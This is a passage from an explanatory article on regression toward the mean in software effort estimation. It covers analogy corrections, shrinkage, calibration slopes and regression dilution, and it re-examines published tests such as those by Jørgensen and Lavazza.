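Finally, the correlation c found among old projects has to hold for new ones. Even if it does, a company with few records can't measure it well. One of the data sets in the 2003 paper has 16 projects and a c of 0.30, for which the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.23 to 0.69. The data are therefore compatible with keeping anywhere from none to just over two-thirds of the analogue's distance from the mean.

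### Averaging several analogues

With one analogue per project, equal spread is a reasonable assumption because both values are results of single projects. An average of several analogues varies less than single projects do, since some of their good and bad luck cancels out. The 2003 formula does not account for this, so it corrects too much.

Suppose hours per function point have variance V in the reference group, and that the new project and its k analogues all correlate with one another at p. The variance of the analogues' average is then

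V × (1 + (k − 1)p) / k.

The covariance between the average and the new project (the average product of their distances from the mean) is pV. The best linear weight is the covariance divided by the variance of the average:

best weight = kp / (1 + (k − 1)p).

The correlation c divides the same covariance by the two standard deviations instead, which gives

c = p√k / √(1 + (k − 1)p).

c and the best weight are equal for a single analogue. With more than one, c is smaller unless p is 0 or 1. The table uses a p of 0.3 and applies both weights to analogues that average 5.7 hours per function point, in a group that averages 17.5.

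| Analogues averaged | Best weight | c | Estimate with the best weight | Estimate with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 10.9 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 9.5 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 7.9 | 11.7 |

With three analogues, a project of 200 function points should take about 2,170 hours, but the formula with c predicts 2,530. The gap widens with more analogues. As their number, k, grows, the best weight approaches 1, because luck nearly cancels out in the average of very many equally similar projects. But for p = 0.3, c never rises above 0.55.

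The worked example in the 2003 paper has this problem too, since it averages three analogues and sets c at 0.5. Under the same assumptions, those values imply that p is 0.38 and the best weight is 0.65, so the adjusted figure should be 9.8 hours per function point instead of 11.6.

Animal breeders have long used the best-weight formula to predict a cow's future yield from her past records. Mikail, Cue and Bakir (2019), in *Most Probable Producing Ability as a Within-Herd Management and Culling Tool*, estimated from 7,694 milk records on three Turkish state farms that two yields of the same cow correlate at about 0.31. For a cow with one record, the formula therefore predicts a next yield 31% as far from the herd average as that record. With three records, the figure rises to 57% of their average distance, so a cow whose three yields averaged 1,000 kg above the herd would be expected to yield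 about 570 kg above it next time.

Repeated milk records all come from the same cow, but each added software analogue is less similar to the new project than the last, so p tends to fall as k rises. An estimator can avoid relying on a single p by calculating the two standard deviations from past projects and multiplying c by their ratio, as in the general rule.

Lavazza and colleagues averaged two or more analogues and found a correlation of 0.81 between these averages and the actual results. The standard deviation was 0.24 for the actual results and 0.19 for the averages. They judged these similar enough to use 0.81 as the weight. The general rule, which accounts for the difference in spread, gives a weight of 0.81 × 0.24 / 0.19, or about 1.02, which means no pull toward the mean. That figure is uncertain because it comes from only 20 projects, but it shows that a moderate difference in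 spread can cancel the whole correction.

### Which projects to pull toward

The choice of reference group can determine the direction of the correction as well as its size. The 16 projects in the 2003 data set include ten centralised systems and six distributed ones, which run on several computers and took far longer per function point. Project 8 was a centralised system, and its closest analogue took 3.8 hours per function point. Jørgensen and colleagues gave the average for centralised projects as 2.9, so with a c of 0.3 the formula lowers the estimate to 3.2. The average for all 16 projects was 5.3, and using that average instead would have raised the estimate to 4.8.

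They used separate means because they thought projects of both kinds were unlikely to regress toward the same value. Azzeh and colleagues likewise recommend dividing the records into more uniform subsets. *Analyzing the Relationship between Project Productivity and Environment Factors* (2017) chooses analogues by the conditions in which a team works and pulls them toward the average of all the projects in its training data. This is reasonable if the projects form one population, but misleading if they fall into distinct groups like the centralised and distributed systems.

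A reference group can also be too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky describe the trade-off in forecasting a book's sales. The class of all hardcover novels provides plenty of data but mixes very different books. Other books by the same author are more comparable, but there may be so few that the new one falls outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that books on the same topic may be the best compromise. In estimation by analogy, the reference group also has to be larger than the set of closest analogues. If the two were the same, M would equal A and there would be no correction.

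Once the estimator has chosen a group, c should come from the same group as M. Suppose that closest analogues always belong to the same group as the new project, and that the groups have the same internal spread. The correlation across all projects is then

c across all projects = b + (1 − b) × c within a group,

where b is the share of the total variance that is due to differences between the group means. If b is 0.75 and analogues have no predictive value within a group, c across all projects is still 0.75. That correlation reflects only the fact that slow groups are slow and fast groups are fast, which the group mean already takes into account. In the example with A = 5.7 and M = 17.5, a weight of 0.75 gives about 8.7 hours per function point, when the right answer would be 17.5.

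Jørgensen and colleagues calculated the correlation, c, over all 16 projects but M separately for each type of system. When calculated in hours per function point, the correlation in their published data is 0.76 over all 16 projects, −0.12 among the ten centralised ones and 0.28 among the six distributed ones. These samples are too small to establish the true correlations, but nearly all of the apparent predictive power came from the difference between the two types. In their version of the formula, Phannachitta and colleagues calculate both M and the correlation within one group.

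The right weight to give past results can also differ from group to group. *Methods of estimating repeatability and most probable producing ability in beef cattle* (1971) estimated the correlation between the weights of calves from the same cow as 0.34, 0.00, 0.35 and 0.14 in four Angus herds, but used a pooled value of 0.31 for every cow. If the separate estimates are right, 0.31 is much too high for two of the herds.

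In the same study, the choice of comparison group made a large difference. With three calves per cow, predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with the cow's later results when each calf was compared with the whole herd that year, and 0.36 when it was compared with calves by the same sire that year.

### Hours per function point, or function points per hour

The corrected estimate depends on whether speed is expressed as hours per function point or function points per hour, even though the two measures contain the same information. In the main example, 5.7 and 17.5 hours per function point correspond to 0.175 and 0.057 function points per hour. With a weight of 0.5, correcting hours per function point gives 11.6. Correcting function points per hour gives 0.116, which is equivalent to 8.6 hours per function point. For 200 function points, the first correction gives an estimate of 2,320 hours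 and the second gives 1,720.

For the same A, M and weight, correcting function points per hour always gives a lower effort estimate than correcting hours per function point. The gap usually grows when the estimator also calculates the group mean in function points per hour. For example, two projects that took 5 and 20 hours per function point average 12.5 hours. In function points per hour they average 0.125, which is equivalent to 8 hours per function point.

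The choice of scale also changes which analogues the correction affects most. Lavazza and colleagues corrected function points per hour with a weight of 0.81. For one project with very slow analogues, this cut the estimate by 47%, from 2,972 hours to 1,574. For a project with very fast analogues, it raised the estimate by 11%, from 433 hours to 481. If they had corrected hours per function point instead, a weight of 0.81 could not have lowered any estimate by more than 19%.

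The 2003 paper uses both hours per function point and function points per hour. Its text corrects project 8 in hours per function point and gets 512 hours, but its results table gives 506, which comes from making the correction in function points per hour. The group mean of 2.9 hours per function point also comes from averaging function points per hour and inverting the result. Averaging hours per function point directly gives 3.3 for the centralised projects.

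The correlation changes even more, from 0.30 in function points per hour to 0.76 in hours per function point. Measuring in hours per function point spreads the slow projects far apart, so the difference between distributed and centralised systems largely determines the correlation. In function points per hour, the slow projects are close together and the fast ones, which analogues predicted badly, are spread out. Doing the whole calculation for project 8 in hours per function point, with c calculated over all 16 projects, gives an estimate of 590 hours.

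Effort is size multiplied by hours per function point, so an estimator who wants effort estimates to be right on average should correct hours per function point. An unbiased prediction of function points per hour produces effort estimates that are too low on average, although low estimates tend to score well on average relative error. The estimator can instead correct the logarithm of the ratio, which gives the same answer whether the ratio is hours per function point or function points per hour. In the main example, that answer is 10.0 hours per function point, which is closer to a typical result than to the average because a few very slow projects raise the average.

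## Do fitted regression models already allow for it?

Estimation by analogy needs a separate correction because it applies the results of a few past projects to a new one without adjusting them toward the mean. A regression model fits a line to all the past projects, usually by least squares, which already pulls the predictions toward the mean. Correcting them again would normally make them worse. However, least squares doesn't pull the predictions far enough when a model has many predictors and few past cases.

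### The pull built into the line

Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. This is the rule for the best linear prediction, with the means, standard deviations and correlation calculated from past projects. When the line predicts effort from size, its slope is r × (SD of effort / SD of size). The predictions vary as much as the sizes do, multiplied by the slope, so

SD of predictions = slope × SD of size = r × SD of effort.

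If the predictor has a correlation of 0.8 with actual effort, the regression's predictions spread only 80% as widely as the actual efforts. The same holds with several predictors, but the correlation is then between the model's predictions and the actual efforts.

Suppose past projects average 300 function points and 3,000 hours, with standard deviations of 100 function points and 1,000 hours and a correlation of 0.8. The slope of the regression line is then 8 hours per function point. For a project of 500 function points, the line predicts 3,000 + 8 × 200 = 4,600 hours, while scaling up the overall ratio of 10 hours per function point would give 5,000. A manager might try to correct for regression toward the mean by moving the 4,600 a fifth of the way back toward 3,000, to 4,280. But if the relation is a straight line, projects of this size average 4,600 hours, so the new estimate is 320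 hours too low on average. Applied to every project, this second correction raises the average squared error by 7%.

### Too many predictors, too few projects

Least squares fits the luck in past results as well as the real relationships. If a company has records of 20 projects and predicts their effort from five columns of random numbers, some columns will happen to correlate with effort, and on average the model will seem to explain 26% of the variance. Its predictions will spread about half as widely as the actual efforts, although they should not vary at all.

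Even a useful predictor's fit to the original sample is partly due to chance. The explainer *Shrinkage* notes that the correlation between predictions and results almost always falls when someone applies a model to a new sample, and that it falls less if the original sample was large and the predictors were few. *A Single-Sample Estimate of Shrinkage in Meteorological Forecasting* distinguishes a model's "retrospective" fit, on the data used to build it, from its "validation" fit, on independent data. Both sources use "shrinkage" to mean this drop in fit, not a pull toward the mean.

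The calibration slope measures whether predictions are too extreme. To calculate it, a forecaster uses the model to predict new cases, then fits a least-squares line with the predictions on the horizontal axis and the actual results on the vertical axis. If the slope is 0.7, projects predicted to take 1,000 hours more than the average prediction will take, on average, only 700 hours more than the average result. The calibration slope is therefore the shrinkage weight still to be applied to the predictions. A slope above 1 means that the predictions vary too little. The forecaster has to use new cases because least squares always gives a slope of exactly 1 on the data used to fit the model.

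The expected slope depends on how much of the variation in the predictions is real. Call the variance that the predictors can truly explain S² and the variance they cannot explain U. Errors in the estimated coefficients add noise to the predictions. With n past cases and k normally distributed predictors, this gives

calibration slope ≈ S² / (S² + U × k / (n − k − 2)).

The formula has the same form as the weight for correcting the optimizer's curse. The table shows the result when the predictors can explain half the variance.

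| Past cases | 1 predictor | 5 predictors | 10 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

A company that fits a regression model to 20 past projects doesn't need to adjust its predictions if the model has one predictor, but if it has ten, the company should move each prediction more than halfway toward the mean.

A calibration slope of 1 does not show that predictions are right on average. Stevens and Poppe (2019), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, trace the slope to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who called it a measure of "spread". They added 30 mmHg to every prediction from an equation that predicts the difference between blood pressure readings at the clinic and at home. The altered equation overestimated the difference for every patient, by 4 to 60 mmHg, but its slope stayed at 1.015.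 Of 33 medical papers from 2016 and 2017 that reported a calibration slope, 17 used it as their only measure of calibration. A forecaster should also check that the average prediction matches the average result.

### Supplying the missing shrinkage

A company can estimate its calibration slope from past projects by cross-validation. It divides its records into, say, ten parts, fits the model to nine of them and predicts the tenth. It repeats this for each part, so that every project is predicted by a model fitted without that project's result. The slope of the actual results on these predictions estimates the missing shrinkage weight, and the company can multiply each future prediction's distance from the mean by this weight. With 20 projects the estimate will be rough.

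Ridge regression puts the shrinkage into the fitting itself. Instead of minimising the sum of squared errors alone, it minimises

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared coefficients,

where λ is a penalty that the analyst chooses. Large coefficients now have a cost, so the method settles on smaller ones, which bring the predictions closer to the mean. With a single predictor,

ridge slope = least-squares slope × Q / (Q + λ),

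where Q is the sum of the squared distances of the predictor from its mean. For 20 projects, with size in standard deviations, Q is 20, and a λ of 5 keeps 80% of the least-squares slope. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one with the smallest errors on the projects left out.

With several predictors, ridge regression shrinks the model most for combinations of predictors that the data contain little information about. For example, if large projects in the records nearly always had large teams, the data contain little information about large projects with small teams. Multiplying by the calibration slope, by contrast, shrinks all predictions by the same fraction. Either method can shrink too much if the analyst picks too strong a penalty or too low a weight. A ridge model with a well-chosen λ should have a calibration slope near 1, and then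 needs no further correction.

### Errors in measuring size

Two people who count the function points of the same software often disagree. Jørgensen and Kitchenham, in *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, cite an experiment in which the median difference was 12%. Random error in a predictor makes the fitted line flatter, which statisticians call regression dilution. If the error is independent of true size and of effort,

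fitted slope = true slope × (variance of true size / variance of measured size).

Random error in the effort records makes the slope less certain but doesn't flatten it.

The flatter line is usually the right one for prediction. Suppose the true effort is 10 hours per function point, and 80% of the variance in the counts reflects true size, so the fitted slope is 8. A project counted as 100 function points above the mean is, on average, only 80 above it, because high counts tend to be overcounts. It should therefore take 800 hours more than the average project, as the fitted line predicts. An analyst who raised the slope to 10 to correct for the counting error would overestimate by 200 hours.

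The steeper slope is right for predictions from true size. If a client asks for 100 more function points of software, the extra work will take about 1,000 hours, not 800. The flatter line also becomes wrong if the company starts counting more carefully. If the counts are exact, a project measured at 100 function points above average is truly that large, and the flatter line underestimates the work by 200 hours.

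Jørgensen and Kitchenham simulated 3,000 projects in which true effort was exactly proportional to true size, then added random errors with a standard deviation of 10% to both. The slope on logarithmic scales should have been 1, but the fitted slope was 0.80. Dividing the fitted slope by the share of the variance in measured size that is not due to error, also about 0.80, recovers the true slope. Their printed formula instead multiplies the fitted slope by 1 plus the error's share of that variance, which gives only 0.96.

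Excluding projects from the records because of their effort harms predictions. When Jørgensen and Kitchenham removed the quarter of simulated projects with the lowest effort, the slope fell to 0.55. The small projects that remained were mostly those with unusually high recorded effort, which raised the lower end of the line. Removing the quarter with the highest effort as well reduced the slope to 0.32. Companies often select projects this way. One data set that Jørgensen and Kitchenham discuss excludes jobs of under 200 hours, and analysts sometimes drop very expensive projects as outliers. A model fitted to such records pulls its predictions too far toward the mean, even for projects within the range of sizes it covers. Excluding projects by size does not flatten the line any further.

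### Two lines through the same projects

Software researchers have long disagreed about whether large projects take more or less work per unit of size. They usually fit the equation

effort = a × size^b,

which becomes a straight line with slope b on logarithmic scales. If b is below 1, there are economies of scale. With a b of 0.8, for example, ten times as much software takes only 6.3 times as much work. A manager who believed this would merge small projects, while one who believed in diseconomies would split large ones. Jørgensen and Kitchenham cite a survey of twelve studies in which b ranged from 0.66 to 1.49 and eight studies found it below 1. Yet the planning advice that they found from practitioners pointed to diseconomies, because larger projects need more management and support.

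Jørgensen, who works at the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, and Kitchenham argue that the studies' results depend on which variable the researchers chose to predict. Regressing effort on size gives one slope, b₁, and regressing size on effort gives another, b₂. On logarithmic scales,

b₁ = r × (SD of effort / SD of size)

b₂ = r × (SD of size / SD of effort)

b₁ × b₂ = r².

If size determined effort exactly, the product would be 1 and the two equations would describe the same line. With a correlation of 0.8 and equal standard deviations, both slopes are 0.8. Solving the second equation for effort gives a slope of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The same projects therefore seem to show economies of scale in one analysis and diseconomies in the other.

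Both lines predict correctly. The first gives the average effort of projects of a given size, and the second gives the average size of projects that took a given effort, which a client with a fixed budget might want to know. Each line's predictions regress toward the mean, so neither slope necessarily matches the underlying relation. In the simulation, which had no economies or diseconomies of scale, the two slopes were again 0.80 and 1.25.

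Jørgensen and Kitchenham ran both regressions on ten real data sets. Predicting effort from size never produced a statistically significant diseconomy of scale, and predicting size from effort never produced a significant economy of scale. One data set changed from a significant economy to a significant diseconomy when the regression was reversed. Only two gave the same conclusion in both directions, probably because they contained too few projects to show any departure from proportionality. Shape of Code's *Uncertainty in data causes inconsistent models to be fitted* (2016) reports the same reversal in one of the data sets from the 2003 paper on correcting analogies.

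Disputes about pay discrimination have run into the same problem. Studies that predict salary from qualifications find that women earn less than equally qualified men. Reversing the regression shows that women are less qualified than men with the same salary, which seems to indicate unfairness to men.

Some methods allow for error in both variables and produce a line between the two regression lines, but the analyst has to know how much error each variable contains. Shape of Code assumed 10% error, "a number picked out of thin air", and got a line about midway. Jørgensen and Kitchenham doubt that such methods can settle the question, partly because other variables also matter. In one data set, adding project duration to the model lowered b from 0.94 to 0.71. They advise researchers to stop using b as evidence about economies of scale, and instead to run controlled experiments or compare the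 activities in small and large projects. They accept that the equations may still be good for estimating effort.

### Do large projects overrun more?

A similar choice affects studies of whether people underestimate large projects more than small ones. In a hypothetical set of 27 projects, nine should take 200 hours, nine 300 and nine 400. The estimates are equally often 100 hours too low, exactly right or 100 hours too high. Luck during the work is equally likely to reduce the actual effort by 100 hours, leave it unchanged or increase it by 100 hours, whatever the estimate was. The estimates are therefore unbiased for small, medium and large projects.

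| Hours | Average estimate for projects that took this long | Average actual effort for projects with this estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 | 250 | 250 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 400 | 350 | 350 |
| 500 | 400 | 400 |

Grouping the projects by actual effort suggests that people underestimate large projects, because those that took 500 hours had an average estimate of 400. Grouping them by estimated effort suggests the opposite, because projects estimated at 500 hours took 400 on average. The first grouping picks out more projects that ran into bad luck, and the second picks out more whose estimates were too high.

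Published studies follow this pattern. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes a comparison of 13 studies. All seven that measured size by actual time or cost found that people underestimated larger tasks more, while those that used predicted time or budgeted cost found little or no underestimation of larger tasks. *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?* (Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham, 2012) concludes that such observational studies provide no reliable evidence of a size-related bias.

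The disagreement extends beyond software. *Cost overruns on petroleum projects* (Lorentzen and Osmundsen, 2017) lists earlier studies that found a positive, a negative or no significant effect of project size on overruns. *A surprising retrospective task estimation dataset* (Shape of Code, 2024) examines people's estimates of how long a finished task took. It shows that short tasks can look overestimated or underestimated depending on which variable the analysis treats as exact.

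An experimenter can avoid the artefact by setting the size of the task. In one experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, participants predicted how long it would take them to count stacks of paper, and were more optimistic about the larger stacks. So people may really underestimate larger tasks more, but the controlled evidence covers only small tasks and can't explain the overruns of very large projects.

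Grouping by actual effort can also make a useful regression correction look harmful. In the example, the right shrinkage weight is 0.5, and applying it cuts the average squared error by a quarter. After the correction, projects with the same estimate take, on average, as long as estimated. But for the projects that took 500 hours, the average estimate falls from 400 to 350, so a reviewer who looked only at those projects would think the estimators had become worse. Jørgensen (2025), in *Analyzing and interpreting software development cost estimation error*, warns more generally against judging estimators' skill from their observed errors, which also reflect unavoidable uncertainty, selection and mistakes in recording the actual cost.

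## Did the correction improve software estimates in the first tests?

Jørgensen and colleagues were the first to test the correction on software projects. In 2003 they reported that it made estimates by analogy more accurate in all five of their data sets. Lavazza and colleagues tested it on 20 other projects in 2012 and got mixed results. Both papers include enough figures to check where the gains and losses came from. Much of the gain in the 2003 paper came from the group means, and the analogues often added little. The 2012 paper contains an apparent error that undermines its comparison.

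### The five data sets of 2003

Jørgensen and colleagues estimated the effort for each finished project from its closest analogue, with and without the correction, and compared both estimates with the actual figure. They describe two data sets in detail. Data set A has the 16 centralised and distributed systems, and data set B has 20 projects written in Cobol or PowerBuilder. They tested three more sets briefly: one from a master's thesis by J. M. Desharnais, one from Finnish companies and one from a British bank.

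| Data set | Mean relative error, uncorrected | Mean relative error, corrected | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (16 projects) | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| B (20 projects) | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Desharnais | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Finnish companies | 1.54 | 1.06 | 0.12 |
| British bank | 2.34 | 1.5 | 0.01 |

The paper introduces the last three sets as C, D and E but reports their results as D, E and F, so the table is based on the assumption that the order stayed the same.

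A p-value of 0.07 means that if the correction made no difference on average, chance would produce a gain at least this large in 7% of such tests. Jørgensen and colleagues call the gains in A and B significant, although neither meets the usual 5% threshold. A two-sided test, which allows for the correction making estimates worse, would double both p-values. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain, calculated from the printed errors, is −0.03 to 0.19 in data set A and −0.03 to 0.13 in data set B.

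The correction improved 10 of the 16 estimates in data set A and 11 of the 20 in data set B. In each set, about a third of the total gain came from the project with the largest error. In set A, this was project 9, which took 262 hours. Its closest analogue gave an estimate of 702 hours, and the correction lowered that to 585, which reduced the relative error from 1.68 to 1.23.

Mean relative error can make a method look good just because its estimates are low. In *Evaluating Prediction Systems in Software Project Estimation*, Shepperd and MacDonell (2012) give the example of two estimates that are both off by 90 hours. Estimating 100 hours for a 10-hour project is an error of 900%, while estimating 10 hours for a 100-hour project is an error of 90%.

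This bias doesn't explain the gain in data set A. There the correction raised the total estimate for the 16 projects from 21,374 hours to 21,594, closer to the 21,681 hours they took. The mean absolute error also fell, from 458 hours to 355. In data set B the correction lowered the total estimate by 4%, and the mean absolute error fell from 1,005 hours to 911. The median relative error fell in both sets, from 0.36 to 0.26 in A and from 0.34 to 0.31 in B.

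With so few projects, even a real improvement of this size is hard to distinguish from chance. In *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?*, Ihsine and Ihsine (2026) tested a different way of improving estimates, combining the predictions of several models. On one data set, the 77 complete projects in the Desharnais set, they fitted the models to 70% of the projects, scored them on the other 30%, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Combining the models reduced the average error by 6 to 7% compared with the model that had looked best beforehand, but once they allowed for the overlap between the splits, they could not rule out that the true gain was zero.

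### Theoretical and achieved gains

Jørgensen and colleagues also compared the gains with a theoretical maximum. For each project they calculated how far the correction moved the estimate:

theoretical gain = |M − A| × (1 − c),

where A is the closest analogue's hours per function point, M is the group mean, and c is the correlation between analogues and results. This distance averaged 0.94 hours per function point in data set A, but the estimates became only 0.29 hours per function point more accurate. In data set B the figures were 0.42 and 0.07. They took the gap as a sign that some assumptions of the formula did not hold, and that better group means might make the correction much more effective.

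A gap of about this size should appear even if every assumption holds. Moving an estimate by one hour reduces its error by one hour only if the actual result is at least an hour away in that direction. When an analogue is unusually fast, most new projects will be slower, but some will be just as fast or faster, and the correction makes their estimates worse.

Suppose analogues and results follow a joint normal distribution with the same mean and spread. The average absolute error is then proportional to √(2(1 − c)) before the correction and √(1 − c²) after it, while the average distance moved is proportional to 1 − c. So

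expected gain / distance moved = (√(2(1 − c)) − √(1 − c²)) / (1 − c).

This ratio is 0.33 with the c of 0.3 from data set A and 0.20 with the c of 0.7 from data set B. The expected gains are therefore about 0.31 and 0.08 hours per function point, close to the 0.29 and 0.07 achieved. The match is partly luck, since the data aren't normally distributed and the samples are small. But the gap is no reason to think better group means would produce gains several times as large.

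### Testing on the same projects

Jørgensen and colleagues calculated the group means and the correlation from the same projects they then estimated. Each project's actual result therefore influenced its corrected estimate but not its uncorrected one. They acknowledge that leaving each project out of the calculations for its own estimate would have been more correct, but say they checked this for the analogy models and found only small changes.

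The effect on the correction was larger. The table shows the error in data sets A and B when each project's result is left out of its group mean, with c kept at 0.3 and 0.7. It also shows the error from ignoring the analogues and using only the group mean. All averages are in function points per hour, as in the paper's results.

| Method | Mean relative error, data set A | Mean relative error, data set B |
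|---|---|---|
| Closest analogue, uncorrected | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Correction as published | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Group mean alone | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Correction, leaving each project out of its group mean | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Group mean alone, leaving each project out | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Correction toward the mean of all projects in the set | 0.42 | 0.41 |

In data set A, leaving each project out of the group mean used to correct its estimate halves the gain, from 0.08 to 0.04. Each group has only six or ten projects, so a single unusual one noticeably changes the mean. Project 9, for example, was so fast that it raised the average speed of the centralised group by 14%. Leaving out its result raises the relative error of its corrected estimate from 1.23 to 1.45.

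The group mean alone did as well as the correction in data set A, because analogues had little predictive value within the groups. An estimator could have skipped the search for analogues and multiplied the new system's size by the average for its type, centralised or distributed. With productivity measured in function points per hour, c is 0.3 for all 16 projects, but −0.30 for the ten centralised ones and 0.41 for the six distributed ones. These samples are tiny, but they give no reason to put any weight on a centralised project's analogue.

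The improvement in A also depended on dividing the projects by architecture. Correcting toward the mean of all 16 projects would have raised the mean relative error from 0.39 to 0.42. Architecture is a sensible basis because an estimator knows it before work starts, but Jørgensen and colleagues chose it after seeing how much the two types differed in these data. They also used one analogue per project because two or three did not improve accuracy, and they removed one very large project. A company applying the method to new projects would have to make such choices without knowing the results.

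Data set B gives better support for combining analogues with a mean. The correction had a lower error than the closest analogue or the group mean, and leaving each project out reduced the gain only from 0.05 to 0.04. Moving estimates toward the mean of all 20 projects still helped, so the result depends less on how the projects were grouped.

The correlation in data set B, though, comes largely from two projects. Projects 15 and 16 were both unusually fast, and they are similar in size, at 737 and 780 function points, so each is the other's closest analogue. Both have a recorded effort of 816 hours. Without these two projects, c falls from 0.72 to 0.24. They are also much of the reason the group mean performed poorly. For the other 18 projects, the error is 0.45 for the group mean alone (calculated without the project being estimated), 0.48 for the closest analogue and 0.43 for the correction.

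### When the correction replaces the analogue

In the other three data sets, the correlation between analogues and results was very low, and Jørgensen and colleagues found no distinct groups like those in A and B. They therefore moved each estimate almost all the way to the mean of its whole data set, as the formula requires when c is near zero.

These three sets therefore compare copying the closest analogue's hours per function point with using roughly the same average for every project. The average was more accurate in all three sets, reducing the mean relative error by 17%, 31% and 36%. That is good evidence against copying an analogue that has no record of predicting well. The results provide little evidence about whether a partial correction works when analogues are moderately informative, which is the case the formula was designed for.

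The poor correlations may also reflect how Jørgensen and colleagues picked the analogues. They used a method very similar to the one for data set B, where the closest analogue was the project nearest in size among those built with the same tools. They might have found analogues worth giving some weight if they had compared the projects in more detail.

The two largest gains also come from the sets where the uncorrected estimates were worst. A positive estimate that is too low is always wrong by less than 100% of the actual effort. Mean relative errors of 1.54 and 2.34 therefore mean that the method greatly overestimated some projects, presumably because their closest analogues had been very slow. Replacing those analogues with an average prevents the largest overestimates, which have the most influence on mean relative error. The paper does not report the individual estimates or the errors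 in hours for these sets, so readers cannot tell how much the typical estimate improved.

### A mixed result from 20 projects

Lavazza and colleagues used projects from Universidad Austral in Argentina and from a software company. Some were student assignments, which the organisers ran as much like industrial projects as possible. Only three of the projects were substantially larger than 200 function points. The researchers left each project out when calculating the mean of its group, which avoids one weakness of the 2003 tests. They also compared the correction with three kinds of regression model that predict effort from size.

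| Method | Mean relative error | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Closest analogues, uncorrected | 49.3% | 25.5% |
| Closest analogues, corrected | 42.3% | 36.0% |
| Least squares on logarithms | 40% | 35% |
| Least median of squares | 50% | 43% |
| Ordinary least squares (16 projects) | 46% | 49% |

Least median of squares fits a line by minimising the median squared error instead of the sum, so a few unusual projects hardly affect it. The figures for the regression models come from the individual errors in the paper. The paper gives no relative errors for ordinary least squares for four of the projects.

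Lavazza and colleagues concluded that estimators should correct estimates that are based on the closest analogues, and that the corrected estimates are about as accurate as those from regression. But the correction made the median error worse. It improved the estimates for eight projects, worsened them for eleven and made no difference to accuracy for one.

The fall in mean relative error came entirely from project 8. It took 723 hours, but the uncorrected estimate was 2,972, an error of 311%. The correction lowered the estimate to 1,574 and the error to 118%. For the other 19 projects, the correction raised the mean relative error from 35.5% to 38.3%.

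Projects 19 and 20 took by far the most work, at 16,809 and 5,221 hours. They needed more than 25 hours per function point, while most of the others needed two or three. Their uncorrected estimates were already too low, at 8,600 and 2,972 hours, and the correction reduced them to 4,484 and 1,488. Lavazza and colleagues acknowledge that the correction moved these estimates in the wrong direction. For the 16 projects whose actual effort the paper reports, the mean absolute error rose from 866 hours to 1,140, mostly because of these two.

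Taken at face value, these results suggest that the correction prevents a few very large overestimates but makes other estimates slightly worse. They also suggest that, for exceptional projects, estimates from analogues are more accurate than those from regression models, which underestimated projects 19 and 20 by 92 to 94%.

### Each estimate included the project's own result

The printed estimates do not support either conclusion, because they appear to include the results they were supposed to predict. The average of project 8's actual effort and project 20's is

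(723 + 5,221) / 2 = 2,972 hours,

which is exactly the uncorrected estimate for both projects. The estimate for project 19 is 8,600 hours, which is the average of its own 16,809 hours and the 392 hours of project 9, the next largest project.

The same pattern fits all 20 projects to within rounding. For 19 of them, the estimate is the average of the project's own effort and the effort of the project closest to it in size. Project 4 has two neighbours equally close in size, and its estimate is the average of all three efforts. The paper omits the actual effort for four projects, but one can calculate it from the estimate and its relative error.

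The paper says the estimates came from the two projects closest in size, excluding the project being estimated. But the most likely explanation is that the search counted each project as its own closest analogue, since its distance from itself is zero.

This error made the uncorrected estimates look much better than they were. Averaging a wrong estimate with the right answer halves the error. The closest project in size to project 19 took only 392 hours, so it gave no indication that project 19 would take many hours. The correction looked harmful partly because it reduced the influence of the project's own result. The comparison with regression was also unfair, because the regression models left out the project they were predicting.

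The error also explains the high correlation of 0.81, which Lavazza and colleagues used as the shrinkage weight. The average of a project's result and an unrelated result that varies equally still has a correlation of about 0.7 with the project's own result.

Multiplying each project's function points per hour by its effort gives its size, so the test can be redone as the paper describes it. When each project's estimate comes from the two other projects closest in size, including any ties, the correlation between analogues and results is −0.29. The mean relative error is about 61% and the median about 44%.

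Because the correlation is below zero, the sensible weight for the analogues is zero. Using the average speed of the other 19 projects instead gives a mean relative error of about 47% and a median of about 36%. This time, the lower mean error does not depend on a single project. Without project 2, where the analogues' estimate is worst, the mean relative error is about 51% for the analogues and 47% for the average speed.

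So moving all the way to the mean would have helped, much as it did in the last three data sets of 2003, because the speed of one project did not help predict the speed of others of similar size. Least squares on logarithms was still slightly more accurate on both measures, at 40% and 35%. None of the methods would have come close for the two projects that took the most hours. For project 19, which took 16,809 hours, the two closest projects give an estimate of about 870 hours and the mean gives about 1,480.

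## Do the gains survive replication and fairer tests?

Later tests support the correction less clearly than the 2003 paper did. An independent team found a small gain in 2005, but on one of its two data sets even the corrected estimates were no better than random guesses. The correction came first in a 2016 comparison of eight ways to use the results of past projects, but in another 2016 study by the same researchers it did slightly worse than leaving the analogues uncorrected.

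### An independent replication

In 2005 Shepperd and Cartwright repeated the original test on two other small data sets. Shepperd, Counsell and Ajienka (2018), in *The role and value of replication in empirical software engineering results*, later calculated from the published results that the mean absolute errors with and without the correction differed by about 0.11 standard deviations. By convention, a "small" effect is about 0.2.

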